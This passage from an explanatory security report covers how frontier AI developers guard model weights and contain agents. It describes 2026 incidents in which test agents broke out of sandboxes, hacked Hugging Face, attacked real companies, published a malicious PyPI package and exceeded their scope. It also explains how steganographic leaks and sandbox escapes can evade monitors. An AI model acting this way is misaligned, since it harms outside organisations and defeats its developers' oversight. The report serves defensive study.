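The number of channels can matter even more. If a limit of 100 kilobytes per second applies separately to each of 1,000 servers, a thief who controls all of them can take the whole uncompressed model in under three hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined rate of all data leaving the protected area.

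A slow theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues put the thief's chance of finishing at (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the length of the theft in days. If p is 2%, a theft that takes 116 days succeeds about 10% of the time, compared with about 86% for one that takes 7.2 days. A developer that assumes a thief won't compress the weights could therefore badly overestimate its safety.

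Brown and colleagues also studied some defences and found forensic watermarking the most promising. The developer makes small changes to the weights that identify a copy as its own. This is inexpensive and can help show where a stolen model came from, but it doesn't slow the theft.

#### Anthropic's preliminary limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" for the environments that hold its weights. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very hard to finish before being detected, but it did not claim to have reached that point. Anthropic said that unusual traffic could already trigger a block, and that setting the limits had forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

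Anthropic gave no rate, and no figures seem to have been published since. Outsiders cannot put the limits into the formula without knowing the rate and whether it applies to one server or a whole site. The most informative work since then is research on servers that cannot simply be cut off, some of it with an Anthropic co-author.

### Servers that have to send out answers

A server that runs a model for the public needs access to the weights and must also send data to outside users throughout the day. If a company's servers produce 100 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word) and each token takes 4 bytes, their normal output is 400 gigabytes a day. Any limit on the volume of outgoing data has to allow at least that much, and at that rate an attacker could send out a 1-terabyte model in two and a half days.

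A thief wouldn't get that full rate. Answers go to whoever asked the questions, so the thief would need accounts to receive the data. Pages of random characters would soon attract attention, so the thief would also have to hide the data inside answers that look normal (steganography), and only part of each answer can carry hidden data. If that part were 1% of all output, the theft would take 250 days without compression, or about 16 days if the files were compressed to a sixteenth of their size.

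Pictures, speech and video make this worse because they take up much more data than text, so a thief can hide more stolen data in them. A volume limit on these servers is still worth having because it rules out the fastest thefts, but it protects little by itself, so the developer also has to check what the answers contain.

### Checking answers for hidden data

Filters can catch crude attempts to hide weights in a model's output, such as long runs of digits or text that no model would normally write. They are less useful against a thief who picks among wordings that all sound natural. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this that doesn't depend on how the text reads.

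A model writes by choosing each token partly at random. The computer generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed. With the same model, question and seed, a second run should produce the same answer, so a server that has altered its answers to carry hidden data will not match an honest rerun. The system works as follows:

1. The server that handles customers' requests logs every question, answer and seed.
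2. An isolated verification server picks some of them at random and reruns them with a trusted copy of the model and its software.
3. The security team investigates differences that are too large to be innocent.

Some differences occur without any theft, because chips round their calculations slightly differently from run to run, and this occasionally changes which of two tokens the model outputs. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. A thief can hide data in those tokens, but far less than in the full text.

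The rerun takes less compute than generating the answer did, because the verification server already has the whole answer and can process it in a single pass instead of one token at a time.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they estimated that the hidden data that could get past the check was at most 0.5% of the traffic. This would slow a thief by a factor of at least 200, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

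That estimate is for uncompressed weights. If a thief could compress them by a factor of 16, the 200 days would shrink to less than two weeks. But the 0.5% is an upper bound, and a real thief would probably achieve less.

The false positive rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10^-2 (1%) in their abstract, but as 10^-2 percent in their introduction, which is a hundred times lower. A service that writes 100 billion tokens a day and checks one in a hundred would wrongly flag 10 million tokens a day at the higher rate and 100,000 at the lower. Both are too many for people to investigate one by one. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how to combine the flags into an alarm.

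The method also assumes that the thief can't access the verification server or the logs, that nobody can predict which answers will be rerun, and that data can leave only through the answers. A rerun can't expose a leak that the model would produce when run correctly, because the trusted copy would produce the same answer.

#### Adding up weak evidence

An attacker who steals the weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any single answer to detect the theft. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines evidence across answers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

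Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contained a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it didn't. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ controls how strongly the score reacts, and the monitor sets it using only earlier answers.

For example, suppose honest answers contain such a mismatch 20% of the time and λ is 2. The score is multiplied by 2.6 after a mismatch and by 0.6 otherwise. On honest traffic, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. If a thief's changes raise the mismatch rate to 60%, the score typically grows by about 45% per answer and passes 200 after roughly 14 answers.

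Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm to go off when the score reaches 200. A probability theorem guarantees that a score of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever getting that high on honest traffic, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for errors in estimating q raises the limit on the total risk of a false alarm to 1%. The full monitor averages seven scores, which cover mismatches that are progressively harder to explain by rounding.

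They tested it on four open models by resampling recorded answers into 1,000 streams of 250 answers each. The results depended on whether the thief knew the seed:

- **Without the seed**, the thief can't tell which changes would look innocent. The monitor caught every stream on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers.
- **With the seed**, the thief can confine changes to places where rounding could explain them. The monitor caught one model's leak in every stream at 0.026 bits per token, but on another model it caught none at 0.030 bits per token.

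Honest traffic never set off the alarm. A simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous missed every theft without the seed and raised a false alarm on every honest stream. The earlier work hadn't proposed such a rule, so the comparison is a little unfair to it, but it shows why how a company combines the flags matters.

In the example of 100 billion tokens a day, a leak of 0.03 bits per token amounts to about 375 megabytes a day. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over seven years, or about five and a half months if the thief made it 16 times smaller, even if the thief received every answer the company sends. Limiting the leak to this rate gives real protection against bulk theft but, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge, it does not protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in fewer than 9,000 tokens, about a dozen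 pages of text. The servers that write answers should therefore never be able to read the keys that protect stored weights.

The guarantee on false alarms holds only while traffic resembles the sample used to estimate q. The public's questions change constantly, and a thief can choose what to ask, so a company would need to recalibrate often. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it uses either method on its servers.

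A leak that takes years can still be dangerous, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so in three years. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a stolen model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. This is true of its commercial value, since newer models replace old ones within months.

### Air gaps and Security Level 5

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. It described its limits on outgoing data as a step towards that.

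The most detailed public plan is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit includes security staff from leading AI developers and takes its name from the highest of RAND's five security levels. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, and a budget of up to $1 billion.

Thiergart and colleagues would put the development and internal use of the most sensitive models on an air-gapped network. It could span several sites, linked through two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product wouldn't expose the traffic. Inside it, the weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves" with the following rules:

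- Only tested and signed software may run, which is application allowlisting in its strictest form.
- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave, so an intruder who takes over the software can't raise the limit.
- Each enclave stays within one building, and no network connects it directly to another enclave.
- Anything too large for the cap leaves on encrypted drives that people carry.

The hardware cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. A public service fails this condition, since the one in the example above sends out as much data as a 1-terabyte model every two and a half days. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research, where a model may be worth more for internal work than as a product. The air gap would give much less protection to a model that the company also sells, because a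 thief could try to steal the copy on the public servers.

#### What it would cost research

Researchers could no longer write and run code interactively next to the weights. Someone studying a model's internals would have to write the code elsewhere, have it tested and signed, and then send it in, repeating the process for each small change. Work that now takes an afternoon of trial and error could take days.

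Training one model across several sites might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could carry drives between sites once a day to keep the copies synchronized, and they ask for better ideas. To save bandwidth, a company might also have to remove a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, which would make the model harder for outside researchers to study.

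The buildings would have no ordinary windows and no wireless devices, and two of the most thoroughly vetted employees would have to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough for this without government help.

#### The case for preparing early

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a state's highest-priority operations. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. The US government would then own full-scale sites, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

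Nevo argues that companies are unlikely to pay for this themselves. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't. Nevo accepts that security trades off against speed, and therefore proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. Nevo says that developing them would not in itself slow AI down. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

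This argument is strongest for chips and buildings. A developer that discovers in 2028 that its model needs tamper-resistant chips can't have them designed and made in six months. The argument is weaker for working practices such as signed code and second approvals, which a company can adopt quickly and which already help against ordinary criminals. The claim that preparing doesn't slow a developer down is also slightly overstated, because the engineers who would build these systems are often the ones who keep today's systems secure.

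An air-gapped network also needs rules for what a model may do inside it. Thiergart and colleagues expect models to write and run research experiments there, outside the weight enclaves, on confined machines with limited privileges. They note that many defences against states would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out or sabotage research, but their first draft contains no measures specific to that threat. The safety of those experiments would depend largely on how well the machines contain a model that is good at breaking out of them.

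## Isolating a running model, and the failures of 2026

Developers can isolate a running agent with a process sandbox, a filtered container, a virtual machine or a separate network, listed here from weakest to strongest, and they usually combine several of these. Their strength depends mainly on where the limits are enforced, because an agent that takes full control of its environment can switch off any limit that operates inside that environment.

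### Four barriers, and what full control does to them

Programs open files and send data by making requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process sandbox makes the kernel block certain requests from one program and from anything that program starts. It adds almost no delay, which makes it practical on a laptop. But an agent in the sandbox still sends requests directly to the kernel that runs the rest of the computer. If the agent uses a flaw in that kernel to gain root (full control of the operating system), the sandbox can no longer contain it.

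A container gives a program its own files and its own view of running processes, but normally shares the host computer's kernel. Developers who run untrusted code therefore filter the requests that the container makes to the kernel. A simple filter rejects types of request that the program should never need. gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, instead puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host kernel. The substitute handles most requests itself and passes few on. An agent with root access inside such a container controls the container's contents, but to get out it still has to break the substitute kernel and then find a flaw it can reach in the host kernel.

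A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A program outside it, called a hypervisor, provides its memory, storage and network connection. An agent with root access inside the virtual machine can defeat the controls there, but the hypervisor still controls what the machine can access. To escape, the agent needs a flaw in the hypervisor or an opening that the developer left on purpose, such as a shared folder. The drawbacks of a virtual machine are a slower start and higher memory use.

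Putting a computer on a separate network limits where it can send data, whatever is running on it. Firewalls on other machines enforce the limits, so they can hold even after an agent has taken over the computer. The limits fail if the agent can change the firewalls' settings or take over a machine that is allowed to communicate both inside and outside the separate network.

Products mix controls of both kinds, so the number of controls is not very informative without their locations. The virtual machine for Claude Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic says that two of them operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work against an agent with root access. The other four would not, and Anthropic deliberately kept those minimal.

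### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a different barrier for each of its main agent products, partly based on whether a typical user could judge what the agent was about to do.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Main barrier | What the user has to judge | What a runaway agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container, deleted after the session | Nothing | The container |
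| Claude Code | The user's computer | Process sandbox | Commands that need extra permission | The project folder |
| Claude Cowork | The user's computer | Virtual machine | Which folder to share | The shared folder |

The claude.ai design is the safest for the user and the most limited, because the agent can't reach the user's computer. Anthropic's main task there is ordinary security work, protecting its own servers and protecting customers from each other.

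At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user's permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved 93% of these prompts. That rate isn't alarming by itself, since most requests are harmless, but Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Anthropic then added a process sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. The agent rarely has to ask permission within those limits, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

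The sandbox still lets the agent read files outside the project, so preventing theft of login details depends mainly on the network block. The design also allows commands to run outside the sandbox. A process outside it decides whether to sandbox each command, and a careless click or a persuasive planted instruction can let a command run unsandboxed.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic doubts that this form of supervision will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

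Cowork's users mostly aren't programmers, so Anthropic didn't want to rely on them to review commands. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, the user's login details stayed outside, and no component could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's control loop, which consults the model and decides each step, onto the user's computer and kept only code execution in the virtual machine.

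Anthropic says this reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network that the code can reach. That is fair for code, but Anthropic also moved local add-on tools out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. These tools now run like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators have to decide which to permit, much as they would with an application allowlist.

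### Isolation also blinds the security team

Corporate customers asked Anthropic why their EDR software couldn't monitor what Cowork was doing. The virtual machine that isolates the agent also hides its activity from the EDR software, which detects only a single opaque process. An allowlist on the host has the same limitation, since it can approve the hypervisor but can't check the programs that start inside the virtual machine.

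Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A company could put a second EDR sensor inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained root there could disable it. Monitoring the network from outside the virtual machine avoids that problem and shows where data is going and how much, but not which command sent it. A developer who adds isolation should plan the monitoring at the same time, because the tools already on the laptop will not cover activity inside the virtual machine.

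### A boundary that agents broke: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could build working attacks. The agents ran in isolated containers. According to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026), they could use the network only to install software packages, through an internal service that fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. The service could therefore communicate with both the containers and the internet.

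According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent gained root access on 9 July in the virtual machine around its sandbox. The network controls, which were the stronger barrier, still blocked it when it tried to reach the internet. It then got out by exploiting the package service, as other agents had done a day earlier.

Once outside, the agents looked for the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold them. They found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used these together with flaws in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (processes that handle its live service), gained root access on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under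 13 hours.

Two features of the set-up made this more likely. First, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Second, the agents could communicate through the package service, which they had turned into a message board for requests, stolen login details and working methods. Isolation between the containers had also failed, so one agent's discovery became available to all of them.

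OpenAI says that Hugging Face's staff and agents detected and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff connected the two incidents the next day, after they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings, which OpenAI lists in its report:

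- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service, and around then an internal team saw some of this disallowed access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over the package service at administrator level. They took it offline and repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
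- On 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

The 5 July response closed the routes that staff had found but left a service with known flaws between a hacking test and the internet. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

### A boundary that nobody set: Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, all in test environments belonging to the security firm Irregular. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had checked.

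The agents therefore had no barrier to break. Each had to find a hidden piece of text by attacking a fictional company, and each ended up attacking real ones:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target in four separate runs. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude then used to get further into its infrastructure.
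- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's records for about three months. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

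The search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for an outside review by METR. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records from tests, training and other work. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and this larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The later assessment adds that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, which the July statement didn't mention.

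Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta, too, has said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### Internet access on purpose: the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access for a cyber test, so there was no internet boundary to break or misconfigure. It also turned off some of the models' safeguards. Out-Law reports that the agents had not been told what they must not do online.

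In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to AISI's breakdown, quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The worst was an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). AISI reports in its technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

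The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual amounts of data leaving its research systems, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour. It ended the tests, quarantined the environments and cut off everyone's access to the models.

OpenAI's agents also exceeded their instructions on the open web, during research tasks unrelated to hacking. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that over the summer some agents found developer keys for a Department of Education service, and others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. They don't appear to have obtained any non-public information. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI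 had not confirmed this.

### A filter that let traffic through: OpenAI in September

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models got past the network restrictions the company had tightened after July. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes a configuration error that gave the model limited internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) places the weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A network that blocks ordinary web traffic can still leak if it lets other traffic out.

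OpenAI said that it contained the incident, and NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* describes the access as brief. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but the pause that followed lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which fits an incident on 20 September.

The earlier incidents took much longer to discover:

| Incident | Time from first unauthorized activity to discovery | What revealed it to the tester |
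|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 days, counting from 8 July | An alert about a different attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic's first three | Up to about three months | A search of old test records |
| Anthropic's fourth | About seven months | Preparation for an outside review |
| AISI | About three days | Unusual outgoing data |

AISI found its problem fastest by watching outgoing data, even though it had allowed internet access and had to tell bad traffic from good. In an environment meant to be sealed, any outside contact is a sign of trouble, so Anthropic and Irregular could have found theirs in the first minutes of the first run with an alarm on any outgoing connection.

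### New isolation rules at OpenAI

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then allowed each kind of work to resume separately. The rules it published on 18 August have three main parts:

1. **Workload isolation.** Anything that runs model-written or otherwise untrusted code needs a stronger sandbox. So does software that an agent could take over through the output it processes.
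2. **Network isolation.** If an agent takes over one workload or one supporting service, that alone must not give it access to the internet or to other internal networks.
3. **Continuous testing.** OpenAI is building automated attacks, run by its own models, to keep checking the boundaries.

The term "supporting service" in the second rule addresses the July failure, in which the service for installing packages provided the way out of isolation. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. It applies the strictest controls to all cyber work and to Astra.

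The second rule depends on the barriers being independent. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking each of two barriers. If they are independent, it breaks both about once in 10,000 attempts. If both rely on the same service, a single flaw in it can defeat them together, and the chance rises to about 1 in 100. Real agents learn from failed attempts and share what they learn, so the true odds are worse than either figure.

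The third rule matters because a secure network doesn't stay secure. OpenAI notes that several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap. With only annual tests, the gap would stay open for months, while an agent running thousands of tasks may find it in a day.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also pointed to Astra's hacking ability. Under its own framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the Critical level.

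### Verified sandboxes and automatic stops at Anthropic

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had mostly relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules cover its own tests and those of outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

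- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox.
- Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model itself tries to break out, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution.
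- The prompt lists what is in and out of scope. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the agent goes beyond the scope.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the environment, or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a much stronger safeguard than reading the records afterwards, because in all of Anthropic's incidents the harm was done long before anyone read them.

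Verification would have caught the misconfiguration at Irregular, and checking that the task had a solution would have removed some of the pressure behind the escape at OpenAI. But checks before a test find only the escape routes that the checkers think of. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had already used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. For tests that need the internet, as AISI's did, Anthropic will work with outside evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

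Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, mostly as part of work that began in April. Anthropic says this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now bars internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this setup "an offline world". The company had promised in September to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Condon reports that OpenAI expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged.

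During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents running its own models to attack the new defences, which were the strongest it had put in place by then. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it restarted training.

In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said only that it had found no way out that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitoring. There could still be a route that takes effort, or an easy one that sets off an alarm. The statement is probably an honest description of what testing can establish, but it means that OpenAI depends on its monitors, and on how fast people respond to them, as well as on isolation.

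One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An organisation that promptly installed every official update would still have been vulnerable. Updates alone therefore give an AI developer limited protection when its models can find flaws that nobody has recognised.

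OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorized actions. The incidents under review vary widely in severity, so this figure is not a count of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

### Operational error or misaligned model?

The companies have given two explanations for these incidents. One is that people configured the environments badly and the models did the task they were given. The other is that the models' alignment failed, meaning they were willing to do things their developers would not want. Which explanation is right affects what needs fixing, and Anthropic has changed its mind about it.

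On 30 July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around the model). Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. A month later, Anthropic described "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". In its fuller assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

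Anthropic reached this view partly through experiments on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly included this judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then edited the record and let the model continue. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but had no clear effect on what it did. When they inserted a line stating that it was connected to a live computer on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the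 next action, but only 40% if three more steps had passed.

Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The experiments are good evidence of recklessness, because the model continued even when it acknowledged that it might be doing harm. The evidence about what the model "really" believed is weaker, and Anthropic has less confidence in the tools it used to examine the model's internal state.

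The operational reading still has considerable merit. Anthropic maintains that the incidents wouldn't have happened in a properly isolated environment. The prompt gave Claude false information, set no limits on where to look, and in one case used a real company's name for the target. The exercise might have misled some human testers too. But even according to the July statement, a person would probably have noticed something wrong while hunting for a phone number and money to open a real account.

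The AISI tests are harder to explain as a configuration error, because the internet access was intentional. AISI could have given its agents clearer rules, but a person hired to test security would not usually need to be told to leave strangers' software alone. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, which also suggests that the model matters, although a fair comparison would need the number of runs for each model.

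OpenAI's case fits the operational reading worst, because its agents broke through barriers they had no permission to cross. The company first said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". In its technical report, it accepted the word "misaligned" but called the case "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

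The Hugging Face incident was unusually bad, but the rest of the report makes it difficult to accept as an outlier, because the behaviour behind it had become fairly common. In May, agents had attacked the same package service during training on ordinary tasks, including completing a spreadsheet. OpenAI also found that probing of forbidden infrastructure increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it.

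Both readings are partly right, but the alignment reading is the safer assumption when deciding how to contain the next model. A developer that blames only the configuration will expect the next gap to be harmless if the model is well aligned. In Anthropic's simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, though simulations may not predict behaviour on the real internet. But 30% is still far too high to rely on the model to restrain itself instead of using a sealed environment.

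### Would production safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI has argued that the public was never exposed to the same danger, because the models in the July test ran without the safeguards that protect its products. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed that its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident", and based this on "retrospective testing". The technical report it had published six days earlier gives the basis in more detail:

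- Filters on the company's products would have flagged the models' answers to the ExploitGym tasks as unsafe.
- In preliminary experiments, the standard product software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs that OpenAI tested.

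This is reasonable evidence that an ordinary customer's agent would have been much less likely to do the same thing, but it doesn't quite support the word "prevented". The report's heading says only that the safeguards would have *detected* the incident as unsafe. Detection stops an attack only if the system blocks the action or someone responds in time, and in June OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test continue.

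A hundredfold reduction can also leave a lot of risk when a company runs many agents. Suppose that half of all runs would attack outside systems without safeguards, and that the safeguards cut this to 0.5%. In 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99%

Most attempts would fail. But the July agents passed their successes to each other, so one might have been enough.

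The first item in OpenAI's list, filters that block hacking tasks, would have prevented the incident mainly by preventing the test. Developers turn these filters off because they need to know what a model can do at its most dangerous, and they will have to do so for each new model. The claim therefore applies to OpenAI's products and offers little reassurance about its laboratories, where the incident happened.

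Anthropic made a similar claim in July. When it later tested the claim, it found that the cyber filters on a newer model would have blocked its three main incidents, and that Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

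OpenAI's claim also assumes that agents could not have evaded the safeguards. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

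## Limits on who may use a model and what it will do

The safeguards that OpenAI switched off for its July tests normally limit customers' access to the full abilities of its models. OpenAI applies several of them in turn to a request, because each one sometimes fails.

### From the account to the logs

A developer can first limit what a model will do based on the account that sends the request. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI flags some users as potentially high risk and trained Astra to refuse them a wider range of requests, including ones with both innocent and harmful uses. Two people who ask the same question about a server's weaknesses may therefore get different answers. But a criminal with a new account has no history to flag, so later safeguards have to allow for malicious users who haven't been flagged.

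Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and people try to defeat that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works on particular questions, while a universal one works on most questions in a field. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), because an amateur's weapon project would probably need dozens of answers. The company accepts that its protection is weaker when someone needs only a little help to cause harm.

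Classifiers check both the request and the answer, and can block a reply that the main model would otherwise give. Anthropic began building the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 by describing three kinds of use: prohibited, clearly harmless, and permissible but close to the dangerous subject. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At launch, these classifiers covered only biological weapons. OpenAI has also added classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity instead of its text.

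Real-time classifiers have to be fast and use little compute. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate classifiers over stored conversations. These can't stop an answer but can reveal a successful jailbreak. Some misuse is visible only across many requests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of the company's own report, describes attackers who took over a customer's account and used it against that customer. Anthropic caught several of them only by comparing requests over time, and is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) concludes that AI helps attackers less by inventing exploits than by letting them work faster, on more targets, with fewer resources. Much of that work looks harmless one request at a time, which is another reason to look at whole campaigns.

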